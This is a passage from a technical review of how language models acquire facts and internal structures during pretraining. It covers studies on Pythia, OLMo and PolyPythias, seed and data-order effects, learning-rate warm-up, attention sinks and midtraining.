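Biderman and colleagues looked for the point in Pythia's training at which frequency starts to matter. For each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they counted how often the main entities in the question and its answer had appeared together in the text read up to a given checkpoint. They put four solved examples in each prompt and required an exact answer. In models with 2.8 billion weights or more, accuracy began to track these counts after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. Earlier checkpoints didn't show the pattern, and smaller models largely lacked it. (The doubts about the recorded order for Pythia 2.8B matter little here, since the total count over 65,000 steps hardly depends on the order.)

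Biderman and colleagues call this a phase change, but it may partly reflect how they measured recall. Smaller models rarely answered correctly, and when accuracy is close to zero for common and rare facts alike, it can't show an effect of frequency. The correct answers for many common facts may have been gaining probability long before step 65,000 without yet being ranked first. Plotting the log probability of correct answers against frequency at each checkpoint would help distinguish a real phase change from an effect of the measurement.

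### Frequency and transfer in 12 languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, asked OLMo-7B for the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages, at checkpoints up to step 400,000. They required the full answer to appear in the model's output because different answers can begin with the same token, as "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" both do with "Ant".

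In English, accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000, or 209 billion tokens, and hardly improved afterwards. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off far earlier, typically before step 2,000, and at lower accuracy. French, Spanish and Catalan kept improving for much longer. A shared script seems to matter more than language family, since Greek levelled off early while Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet but isn't related to English, kept improving.

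Liu and colleagues attribute most recall to frequency. At steps 5,000 and 10,000, the share of facts recalled was weakly related to how many documents mentioned them. By step 30,000, or about 125 billion tokens, the correlation between recall and the logarithm of frequency was 0.95, and at step 400,000 it was 0.93. The Pythia result came at a similar point, 136 billion tokens, but this may be a coincidence because the models, questions and scoring were different.

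These high correlations don't mean that frequency determines which facts a model will recall. The researchers also tried to predict whether the model would recall each fact, using the best frequency threshold for each language. In English, a threshold of 108 documents predicted 82% of outcomes correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have done almost as well. In the other languages, accuracy ranged from 60% to 84%.

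Many of the errors were facts that the model recalled even though few documents mentioned them in that language. Arabic had 209 of these and Catalan had 384. Liu and colleagues attribute them mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are usually common. Most involved named entities, and they were especially common in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion. Languages with the Latin alphabet benefited from transfer in a wider range of relations, probably because names often look similar.

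The model's vectors offer some support for this explanation. Prompts for the rare facts that the model recalled became more similar to their English translations than prompts for the rare facts it got wrong. But a clear gap appeared only after about step 50,000, whereas Arabic, Greek and Korean had reached over 60% accuracy on the recalled facts within 20,000 steps, so closer alignment can't easily explain that earlier recall. Guessing could also account for some of the successes, since there are only a few continents. Liu and colleagues note that a causal test would require changing the training data. For example, one could remove the English documents that mention a fact and see whether the model still recalls it in Arabic.

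### Stored, retrievable and ranked first

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) used the same OLMo-7B training run as Liu and colleagues. It tested 160 facts on the final model and on 40 checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps up to step 200,000. The facts were divided into those about locations and those whose answer is a person's name, such as the author of a book. An answer counted as correct if the model ranked the right first token highest. The model first reached 80% accuracy at step 25,000 for locations and at step 70,000 for names.

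From about step 65,000, the right name was among the model's top ten candidates much more often than it was first. The model could retrieve many of these names but still had to learn to rank them above the others. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names take longer because the training text contains far more well-known people than well-known places.

The number of possible answers may explain part of the difference. The "location" group also includes athletes' sports and countries' official languages, which have few plausible answers. There were only 47 name facts, so one fact changes the accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The first checkpoint to reach 80% may therefore have done so partly by luck.

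Merullo and colleagues found cases where a relation was well organized before the model could use it reliably. At one checkpoint, 65% of the edits worked for the relation between foods and their countries of origin, but the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. This gap closed as training continued. For stars and their constellations, OLMo-7B answered 84% of the questions correctly, even though only 44% of the edits worked and each pair occurred together an average of 21 times in the whole dataset. That is about once every 95 billion tokens, close to the interval at which Chang and colleagues estimate that the gain from earlier exposures would be gone. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts. A linear relation is therefore one sign that a model has stored facts, but a model can also store facts without one.

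Finished models, too, can store a fact but fail to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had encoded more than 95% of them. Their recall failed mostly on rare facts and on questions that reversed the usual direction, such as asking which country has Paris as its capital. Letting a model reason before answering could help. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model uses partly different weights for the same fact depending on the format of the task. So a fact that becomes retrievable in one format may still not be retrievable in another.

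*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the abilities to recognize a fact and to produce it emerge at different points in training, in a consistent order across model families and sizes. A multiple-choice test and an open question can therefore give different dates for the same fact.

Early in training, models can answer some factual questions without knowing the facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied questions such as which of two countries has the larger area, and found that models go through a phase of relying on a frequency heuristic, picking the more common name. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B comes after about 3 billion tokens, so the researchers repeated the first 1,000 steps of training. The heuristic was already dominant at step 200 on tasks about country areas and people's birth years. It will often give the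 right answer for well-known large countries, so a test of recall should include pairs where the less common name is correct.

### Which components take part in recall

At each checkpoint, Hakimi and colleagues also traced which attention heads and MLPs contributed to the model's predictions, keeping only contributions above a threshold. They called a component general if it contributed across the whole sentence, and more specialized if it contributed mainly to the subject and answer, to the answers for one relation, or to the answer for a single fact.

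The number of attention heads taking part grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads came first and increased from 94 to 233. Heads specialized in one relation increased from 8 to 78, and those specialized in single answers from 11 to 99. The specialized heads often changed roles or dropped out, as did some heads in the Pythia circuits that Tigges and colleagues followed. The time when a head forms is therefore a poor guide to when a fact becomes recallable.

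Hakimi and colleagues report high turnover between the last of the 40 checkpoints and the final model. Of the heads that specialized in single answers in at least one of the two, only about 20% did so in both. But the last checkpoint is at step 200,000 and the final model at step 651,581, so the heads may have changed slowly over those roughly 450,000 steps.

All 32 MLPs contributed throughout, most of them in a general role. Around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when accuracy passed 80%, many began to specialize in the answers for particular relations. MLPs looked more stable than attention heads, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers used a much higher threshold for MLPs and, as they acknowledge, each MLP contains thousands of units that could change without altering its overall role.

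### Why late checkpoints may take up new facts less well

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, studied how the state of the MLPs affects later learning. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of many fixed vectors, which the researchers treat as memories. For each layer, they averaged the absolute size of each weighting over 2,000 training sequences and divided by the total, so that the shares p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1. The layer's entropy is

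H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

and knowledge entropy is the sum over all layers. With four vectors used equally, H is 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one has a share of 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.17. A falling value means that the model relies more heavily on fewer vectors, and this is what happened throughout training in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights.

Kim and colleagues then trained checkpoints from different stages on medical abstracts mixed with invented passages from Chang and colleagues' set. Late checkpoints learned less from the invented passages and lost more performance on other tasks. The correlation between knowledge entropy and learning was 0.94. This is weak evidence of a causal link on its own, because anything that falls steadily during training would correlate with a steady decline in learning.

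Changing the weights directly gives better evidence. The researchers took the final checkpoint and strengthened the input weights of the less active half of the vectors before training it on the new text. The model then generally learned more and forgot less, while weakening those vectors had the opposite effect. The strengthened model still did worse than an unmodified mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, so low entropy seems to explain only part of the decline.

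These results may still be consistent with the finding that each exposure has about the same effect at every stage, because Chang and colleagues measured the jump right after an exposure, while Kim and colleagues measured what remained at the end of their training, after some forgetting. When Chang and colleagues gave all checkpoints the same learning rate, the late checkpoint forgot copied sentences somewhat faster than the early one, with decay constants of 0.35 and 0.29. A late checkpoint may therefore gain as much from each exposure but keep less of the gain, unless a low learning rate preserves it.

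The type of training also differed. Kim and colleagues switched the model to a new kind of text, and in their main experiments they used a learning rate of 0.0004 for every checkpoint. For the late 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, that is about four times the rate Chang and colleagues list at 1.5 trillion tokens. For the early one, it is less than one and a half times the original rate. A sudden increase could itself cause forgetting, but it is less likely to be the whole explanation because the decline also appeared at other learning rates and batch sizes. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the decline occurs during ordinary pretraining.

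Continued training can also reverse a model's earlier gains. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracked models over repeated passes through a set of documents. With some training methods, OLMo's accuracy on facts from the documents rose to as much as 49% by the second pass, then fell within a few more passes, even though its predictions of the text kept improving. Widely spaced checkpoints could miss the period when the model could recall such a fact.

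## What runs with different data orders show

Suppose that an attention head's prefix-matching score rises from 0.30 to 0.31 while the model trains on a particular batch. The score might have risen just as much on other text, so the rise alone doesn't measure what the batch did. The causal effect of a batch b is

effect of b = E[M after training on b] − E[M after training on b′]

where b′ is a substitute batch and M is a measurement at some later step, such as the prefix-matching score. Both versions start from the same checkpoint, with the same optimizer state and learning rate, and continue on the same later batches. E is an average over substitutes from the same corpus and over the rounding differences between repeated runs. If the score reaches 0.308 on average after a substitute, the effect of b is 0.002, a fifth of the rise.

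A batch's effect depends on when it appears in training. Text full of repeated phrases may contribute nothing to forming induction heads at step 10 but a lot at step 400. An effect can also fade, as the gain from training on a fact once does, so the result also depends on when researchers measure M.

### Three explanations of an onset

A structure may form at a certain step because particular batches had a large effect, or because the model has by then read enough ordinary text, in whatever order. It may also form because the optimizer has reached a phase that allows it, such as the end of warm-up. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

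| Cause of the onset | If the data order changes | If the learning-rate schedule changes | If other text replaces the batches before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular batches | Onset moves with those batches | Onset stays near those batches | Onset comes later or not at all |
| Amount of data | Onset stays at the same token count | Onset stays at the same token count | Onset stays, if the new text is of the same kind |
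| Optimization phase | Onset stays at the same step | Onset moves with the schedule | Onset stays at the same step |

More than one explanation may apply in a real case. A batch might matter only after warm-up, and a higher learning rate changes how much the model learns from each token. Reshuffling the data keeps the amount of text and the learning rate schedule the same, so it can separate the effect of data order from the effects of those two, but it can't separate those two from each other.

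### Ten seeds at five sizes

PolyPythias is the largest public test of this kind. It has ten runs at each size, which share a schedule but differ in starting weights and batches. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' accuracy on standard questions, the information probes could extract from their activations, and their weights.

Accuracy and probe scores began to improve around step 1,000 at every model size. Probe scores mostly levelled off around step 10,000, while most of the gains in accuracy came later. The researchers therefore describe an initial learning phase from step 1,000 to 10,000 and a critical learning phase from 10,000 to 100,000. Because these boundaries are powers of ten, two seeds can share the same phases even if their timings differ by thousands of steps.

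The weights gave more exact dates. For each checkpoint, the researchers computed 14 statistics, such as the average size and variance of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. The model assumes that a run is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics and probabilities of moving to the others. The fitted model assigns each checkpoint to a state. The researchers used five states at every size, so a run that passes through each state once makes four transitions. The table gives the average step of each transition and its spread across seeds, in thousands of steps.

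| Size | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M, without seeds 3 and 4 | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

(One sentence in the paper puts the two middle transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which doesn't fit these figures.)

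At the four smaller sizes, the dates hardly vary. The zero for the first transition at 160M is partly due to checkpoint spacing. Every seed switched between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, but they may have switched at different steps within that interval.

The 410M models are an exception. Seeds 3 and 4 had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with poor accuracy, so the researchers left them out of the averages. Even without them, the timing of the first transition has a spread larger than its mean. Since no transition can happen before step 0, this suggests that most seeds switched early and a few very late. For example, six seeds at step 5,000 and two at step 57,000 would give almost exactly the reported mean and spread. Van der Wal and colleagues don't explain the variation. The two failed runs may have contributed to it indirectly if they influenced which states the model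 found.

These transitions are not onsets of known structures. A hidden Markov model with five states will usually divide even a smooth drift into five pieces, and it will divide similar runs at similar points. The consistent dates therefore show that the weights develop on a similar schedule across seeds, but not that anything forms suddenly at step 18,000 or 61,000.

### Previous-token heads and predictions

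In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how much attention each head gave to the previous token across ten English stories, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. Induction heads normally depend on heads that attend strongly to the previous token. These heads appeared around step 1,000 in every seed. A single curve fitted to all the models, with only the logarithm of the step as input, accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score among a model's heads.

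The location of the heads varied between runs. In the 14M models, for instance, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. They tended to form slightly earlier in larger models. The data order and starting weights may therefore influence which head develops the function but have little effect on when this happens.

The timing is less precise than the fit suggests. Only four of the 16 checkpoints come after step 1,000, so the study can't reveal differences of a few hundred steps around the onset. Also, if two models' scores both start low and end high, they will be strongly correlated even if one rises somewhat later. Trott measured only attention, and notes that the heads' role in the models' predictions hasn't been tested yet.

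Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared predictions instead. They used five seeds at each PolyPythias size and calculated how much any two seeds disagreed about the next token. If one model gives token s the probability p(s) and another gives it q(s), the disagreement is

KL = Σ p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s)), summed over all tokens

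This is zero when the predictions are identical. Averaged over 4,662 positions in held-out text, it went through four phases at much the same steps in every size:

- Until about step 16, all the models predicted nearly every token with equal probability, so they hardly disagreed.
- From step 16 to 256, they became even more alike as they learned how common each token is.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they began to use context and quickly grew apart.
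- After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did.

The last phase began around when in-context learning improved. The models got better at predicting text throughout, even while they diverged. So a change that happens at the same time in different runs doesn't mean the models learned the same thing. They differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, where one would expect the details of what each model had been trained on to matter more.

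Fehlauer and colleagues warn that warm-up may have shaped these early phases. Warm-up ends at step 1,430, between their checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Every Pythia seed has the same warm-up, so comparing seeds can't show how much it affected the timing.

Van der Wal and colleagues also tested MultiBERTs. The last two phases appeared there too, so they aren't unique to Pythia or to models that predict only the next token. But MultiBERTs has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, so we can't tell from it whether the first two phases occur or how closely the seeds agree on an early onset. The researchers do report that the learning phases they found resemble those that earlier research found in BERT-type models, and come at similar times.

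### What a stable date rules out

If a transition required one particular document, reshuffling would put the document at a random step and the transition would move with it. Over many seeds, the dates would have a standard deviation of

143,000 / √12 ≈ 41,000 steps

The largest spread at the four smaller sizes is 3,500 steps, less than a tenth of this. These transitions are therefore very unlikely to have a unique trigger.

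A trigger that turns up often in the data is harder to exclude. Suppose that a model becomes ready for a transition at a fixed step, and the transition then occurs the next time a certain kind of text appears, which happens at random once every n steps on average. The delay would have a standard deviation of about n steps. The second transition at 160M has a spread of 800 steps, so n could be at most about 800, and the text would have to appear about 180 times or more in a full run. The batch that set off the transition in one seed would then be one of many that could have done so.

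The model might also need to read many such texts. If it needs k of them, the standard deviation of the date is the average date divided by √k. For the second transition at 160M, the spread is 4.4% of the average date, which gives

k ≈ (18,000 / 800)² ≈ 500

Other sources of variation would add to the spread, so under these assumptions k must be at least this large. An explanation that requires 500 interchangeable texts is hard to distinguish from one based on the amount of data.

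Both calculations are rough, because ten seeds are too few to estimate a spread precisely. They also apply only to what the researchers measured. A fact that appears in five documents should become recallable at very different steps in different seeds, even if induction heads form at the same step in all of them.

The stable dates also aren't evidence that timing depends on the amount of data rather than the optimization phase, because every PolyPythias run reaches a given step with the same number of tokens and the same learning rate. The models' representations also change at a pace that roughly follows the learning rate.

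### Separating the starting weights from the data order

If changing the seed changes both the starting weights and the data order but the date stays the same, probably neither matters much, unless their effects happen to cancel in every seed. If the date moves, either or both could be responsible. Suppose a head forms at step 1,000 with starting weights W₁ and data order D₁, and at step 1,300 with W₂ and D₂. A third run with W₁ and D₂ would help explain the difference. An onset near step 1,300 would suggest that the data order was responsible, while an onset near step 1,000 would suggest the weights were. Repeating the first run would show how much the date varies when neither changes.

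Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, combined different starting-weight seeds and data-order seeds in this way. The two kinds of seed contributed similarly to the variation in performance. But they studied fine-tuning, a short period of further training for a particular task, and performance at the end of it does not show when structures form in pretraining.

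For pretraining, PolyPythias includes extra 160M runs. According to EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, three of these change only the data order and three change only the starting weights. However, the checkpoints don't fully match this description.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared the early checkpoints with those of the original Pythia-160M. The three weights-only runs have new random weights at step 0, but by step 1 their weights are exactly the same as the original's, and training continued from there. These runs therefore vary neither the starting weights nor the data order.

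They aren't exact copies of the original run either. The first step had a learning rate of zero, so it didn't move the weights, but it updated Adam's running averages. Tang and colleagues concluded that the program had calculated the first gradient from the new weights, then restored the old ones without resetting the averages. When they calculated updates on this assumption, the results matched the real updates almost perfectly in the part of the network they tested. By the end of training, these models' weights were about as far from the original's as the data-only models' weights were.

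The data-only runs do share the original's starting weights. To check their order, Tang and colleagues used the matrix that turns each token into a vector, which has one row per token. Early in training, a row stays the same until its token appears in a batch. The set of rows that haven't changed by a given checkpoint is therefore a fingerprint of what the model has read. If U_A and U_B are these sets for two runs, their similarity is

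J = |U_A ∩ U_B| / |U_A ∪ U_B|

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The fingerprints of the data-only runs matched neither the original order nor that of any run with an ordinary seed. These runs can show whether a date survives a change of order alone, but anyone who looks up their batches in the indexes for seeds 1 to 3 will read the wrong text.

### What the single-factor runs show about timing

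Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used both sets of runs to study which kinds of text are most useful at each stage. If θ_t is the list of all weights at step t and θ* the list at the end of training, an update's contribution is

‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_{t+1}‖²

A positive value means the update moved the weights closer to their final values. The researchers divided this quantity among individual sequences, using gradients at the published checkpoints and treating the optimizer as plain gradient descent.

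In Pythia-1.4B, scientific and technical text contributed relatively little early in training and more later, while literature did the opposite. In the 160M models, by contrast, scientific and technical text made up a growing share of the least useful sequences. This pattern appeared at similar stages in the runs with different data orders, though one run deviated somewhat more than the others.

Nishida and colleagues also report that the pattern was highly consistent across runs meant to vary only the starting weights, and suggest that data order may matter slightly more. These runs can't support that comparison, because Tang and colleagues found that they had the same starting weights and the same data, so they would be expected to agree. The result for data order is more useful, although the sampled sequences may not be the ones those models read at the time. That shouldn't matter much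 for broad categories of text, because any random sample of the Pile contains a similar mix.

Tang and colleagues also trained 160M models with new starting weights and the original data order. In addition, they repeated the original run with the same seeds and training code version, but on eight graphics processors instead of 32, which changes the rounding errors. They measured how strongly a model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on number sequences the other model wrote. The preference passed between the original and the repeat only about as well as between models that shared starting weights but had different data orders.

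By this measure, rounding differences separated two runs about as much as reshuffling 300 billion tokens did. The definition of a batch effect therefore includes an average over repeated runs. Without that average, a researcher who replaces one batch and gets a different model could mistake accumulated rounding errors for the effect of the batch.

The timing was more robust. When Tang and colleagues paired each checkpoint with a copy of itself, the strength of the transfer changed over training in much the same way in the repeat as in the original. It changed in a clearly different way in another repeat, which used the same seeds but a newer version of the code that turned out to lower the learning rate on a different schedule. The schedule could plausibly explain the difference, but this was a single run and the code may have differed in other ways.

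### Estimating batch effects from a single run

Training a model twice is expensive, and for some questions one run is enough. Lesci and colleagues used a single run to estimate how much training on a sequence improves the model's prediction of it. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics and compares the change in a treated group with the change over the same period in an untreated group. Here the treatment is training on the sequence, and the untreated group is a set of sequences held out of training.

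Let g be the point at which the model trains on a group of sequences and g − 1 the checkpoint before it. Let Ȳ_c(g) be the average log probability of those sequences at checkpoint c, and Ȳ_c(∞) the average for the held-out sequences. The estimated effect at checkpoint c is

τ = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)]

The following numbers are made up.

| | Step 40,000 | Step 41,000 | Step 60,000 |
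|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences trained on between steps 40,000 and 41,000 | −5,000 | −4,965 | −4,920 |
| Held-out sequences | −5,060 | −5,045 | −4,985 |

By step 41,000, the sequences in the first row have gained 35 and the held-out ones 15, so the effect is 20, or about 0.01 per token in a sequence of 2,048 tokens. By step 60,000, the gains are 80 and 75, and the effect has fallen to 5. The two groups already differed by 60 before the model trained on either, so comparing them directly at step 41,000 would give 80 instead of 20.

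The method depends on two assumptions. The first, called parallel trends, is that the two groups would have improved by the same amount on average if the model had trained on neither. Random shuffling makes this plausible. The assumption could fail if the training sequences had many near-copies elsewhere in the corpus and the held-out ones didn't, since training on the copies would also improve the model's predictions of the training sequences. Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated Pythia models to reduce this risk.

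The second assumption is that a sequence has no effect on the model before the step that trains on it. This fails in a second pass through the data, when the model has already trained on the sequence once, so the main analysis stops at the end of the first pass, around step 95,000.

The researchers measured 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They treated all the batches between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on them at once. The immediate effect is therefore an average over sequences the model read up to 1,000 steps earlier, so some of the gain may already have faded.

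The immediate effect of training on a sequence was larger early in training and declined along with the learning rate. Larger models retained more of it, and the 70M model retained none that the method could detect. On average, the effect stopped shrinking about 25,000 steps after the model trained on the sequence. At the end of the first pass, the most recent batches had the largest remaining effect, and many earlier ones no longer had a statistically significant effect.

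Lesci and colleagues propose that a high learning rate makes the model learn more from a new batch but also overwrite more of what it learned before. They conclude that data order and the learning rate determine memorization. With one run per size, however, the two are hard to separate, because the learning rate was falling for almost the whole period and every late batch was trained at a low rate. A run with a constant learning rate would show whether position in the data matters by itself.

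Difference-in-differences can't measure a batch's effect on induction heads in the same way. Each sequence has its own log probability, so some sequences can serve as a comparison for others. An attention head has only one prefix-matching score at each checkpoint, and every batch may affect it, so the model has no untreated head to compare it with. The method is more promising for facts, because researchers could compare facts the model has just been trained on with similar facts that appear only later in the recorded order. They would have to assume that training on one fact doesn't improve recall of the others, which is doubtful for facts that share a subject or a relation.

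### Why memorized sequences can still be evenly spread

Biderman and colleagues also tested whether the position of a sequence in training affects memorization, and found that it made little difference. They gave the 12-billion-weight Pythia model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They expected later sequences to do better. Instead, the number of memorized sequences in each group of 512 closely followed a Poisson distribution,

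P(k) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

where P(k) is the probability of finding k memorized sequences in a group and λ is the average number. This is the distribution one would expect if memorized sequences were scattered at random with the same density throughout training. It held for the models trained on the standard and the deduplicated Pile.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different measurements and statistical methods, but don't test this. The measurements differ enough for both results to be true. To reproduce 32 tokens exactly, the model must rank the right token first 32 times in a row. In the made-up example, training on a sequence raised the log probability by 0.01 per token, which would turn a probability of 50% into 50.5%. A change this small is detectable in an average over thousands of sequences but will rarely alter which token ranks first.

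The sequences a model can reproduce are also unusual. Many are probably standard texts that occur many times in the corpus, such as software licences, or patterns that the model could continue without having read that sequence. A sequence's position in the data would matter little in either case. Biderman and colleagues didn't subtract what the model could have produced without training on the sequence, whereas difference-in-differences is designed to do so.

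The Poisson test may also miss a moderate trend, because it uses only the distribution of the counts, not when each group appeared in training. If the average number of memorized sequences per group rises steadily from 4.5 at the start of training to 5.5 at the end, sequences at the end are 22% more likely to be memorized than those at the start. Yet the variance of the counts is only 5.08, compared with 5 for a constant rate, and a plot of their distribution would look almost the same. Plotting the counts against the training step would be a more direct test.

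## Learning-rate schedules, changes of data mixture and loss spikes

The ten PolyPythias runs at each size share a learning-rate schedule, so the close agreement between their dates doesn't rule out the schedule as the cause. In Pythia, the learning rate climbs for the first 1% of training, peaks at step 1,430 and then slowly falls. Induction heads form during or soon after the climb. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues puts the start of their formation at step 390, when the learning rate is 27% of its peak. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which uses eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models, dates them to step 1,000, when the learning rate is 70% of its peak.

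### Warm-up and the pace of change

Pythia's representations also change fastest at about this time. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, and measured the angle between the directions that the probes used at neighbouring checkpoints. The angle peaked around step 2,000, soon after warm-up, and fell to about 20° by the end of training. (They also describe it as level from step 1,000 to step 10,000. That fits the schedule too, because at step 10,000 the learning rate is still at 99% of its peak.)

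This is weak evidence that the schedule determines when structures form. A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step, so representations should change faster whatever structures are forming. Checkpoint spacing may also contribute to the peak, because the gap between published checkpoints grows from 256 steps to 488 and then to 1,000 over this stretch, which leaves more time for change.

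A simple calculation shows how warm-up could affect the date of induction heads. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the sum of all the learning rates so far indicates how far the weights could have moved. During a linear warm-up of W steps, this sum at step t is

S = t² / (2W)

measured in steps at the peak rate. At step 390 in Pythia, S is about 53. If induction heads start to form when S reaches 53, halving the warm-up would bring the onset forward to step 276, and doubling it would delay the onset to step 552. If the heads need a fixed number of updates instead, the onset would stay at step 390. Testing this would take only the first few thousand steps of training, but nobody seems to have published a run that varies warm-up and dates induction heads.

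Some evidence suggests that the end of warm-up doesn't trigger the onset. Aoyama and colleagues trained each of their own models on a billion tokens, and the onset came at about step 20,300 in one run (2% of the way through) and about step 810 in another (43%). If warm-up lasted the same number of steps or the same share of training in both runs, it couldn't have ended at the onset in both.

Some structures also form long after warm-up. Function-vector heads carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, they appear in Pythia at around step 16,000 and strengthen gradually until the end of training. The learning rate at that step is still within 3% of its peak and falling smoothly, so their appearance doesn't coincide with an abrupt change in the schedule.

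### Changing the learning rate on the same data

The clearest experiments on learning rate concern attention sinks, heads that give much of their attention to the first token regardless of what it is. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports on small models trained for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens from the Pile. The main measurement was the share of heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention.

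Warm-up lasted only 100 steps, and sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. With a lower learning rate, they appeared later and remained weaker, even when the models trained for more steps to compensate. Changing only the batch size had no effect on the measurement. Raising weight decay from zero to 0.5 increased the share of heads with sinks from 15% to 41%, but at a setting of 5 the share fell almost to zero and the model predicted text much worse.

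The point at which an attention sink forms therefore depends on the optimizer, but the effect may be indirect. A lower learning rate also slows the fall in loss, so sinks could form once the model has made a certain amount of progress. Plotting sink formation against loss instead of steps would help test this. Sinks also disappeared when models trained for the same number of steps on a much smaller, repeated set of text, apparently for reasons other than overfitting.

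Different structures can respond differently to the optimizer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) studies attention sinks and massive activations (a few extremely large numbers inside the model), which normally appear together. In experiments with different optimizer settings, sinks tracked how well training was going, while the size of the massive activations varied largely independently of it.

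Learning rate can also change the timing of progress without much effect on the finished model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) compared four peak learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.0012. The higher rates gave a lower loss at first, but the lower rates eventually overtook them. For the two lowest rates, the crossover came well after 200 billion tokens. When the researchers lowered the rate to zero over another 50 or 100 billion tokens, all four versions reached nearly the same loss. An ability that depends on the loss reaching a certain level could therefore appear at quite different steps in models that end up about equally good.

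### Penalizing one structure during training

Researchers can also shift when a structure forms by changing the training objective. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied syntactic attention in BERT-style models, where some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. They measured how well attention alone identified these relations, and separately tested the model's grammar by having it choose between correct and incorrect sentences.

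In ordinary training, the loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000 with all three seeds. Syntactic attention formed at the start of the drop, and accuracy on the grammar test began to improve sharply a little later. Learning-rate warm-up had ended at step 10,000, so the end of warm-up didn't immediately set off the change.

To test whether the attention pattern mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

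L = L₀ + λ · Σ γ(i, j), summed over grammatically linked words i and j

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss and γ(i, j) is the maximum attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The text and learning-rate schedule stay the same.

When a penalty discouraged attention between linked words throughout training, neither syntactic attention nor grammatical ability showed a clear onset. By step 100,000, these models scored 67% on the grammar test, compared with 74% for ordinary models. This is better evidence that syntactic attention and grammatical ability are connected than the order of their onsets, although some of the attention the penalty discouraged may serve another purpose.

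When Chen and colleagues penalized syntactic attention only briefly at the start of training, it formed earlier and more sharply than in ordinary training. Longer penalties delayed and weakened it, and the longest prevented it from forming. Their explanation is that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which penalized models begin to use around step 6,000. A little of that strategy seems to help syntactic attention form afterwards, while too much replaces it. Models did worst when the penalty ended while they were switching to the other strategy.

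Even with the text and learning rate fixed, syntactic attention can emerge earlier or later depending on what else the model is learning. A batch that contributes little to syntactic attention at step 5,000 might contribute a lot if the model had learned different things in its first few thousand steps.

### Why midtraining is hard to interpret

Midtraining is the late stage of training in which developers switch to more selective data and usually also lower the learning rate to zero. In OLMo 2 7B, the rate had already fallen to about a fifth of its peak when midtraining began. It then fell linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens of filtered web pages, academic papers, instructions and mathematics.

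In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) measured how well models write step-by-step instructions for 7,000 goals. Their test, How2Bench, scores a model by the percentage of its answers in which a judge model finds no critical failure. OLMo 2 7B's score rose from 10.4 at the end of ordinary pretraining to 22.3 after midtraining, and Olmo 3 7B's rose from 21.6 to 24.9.

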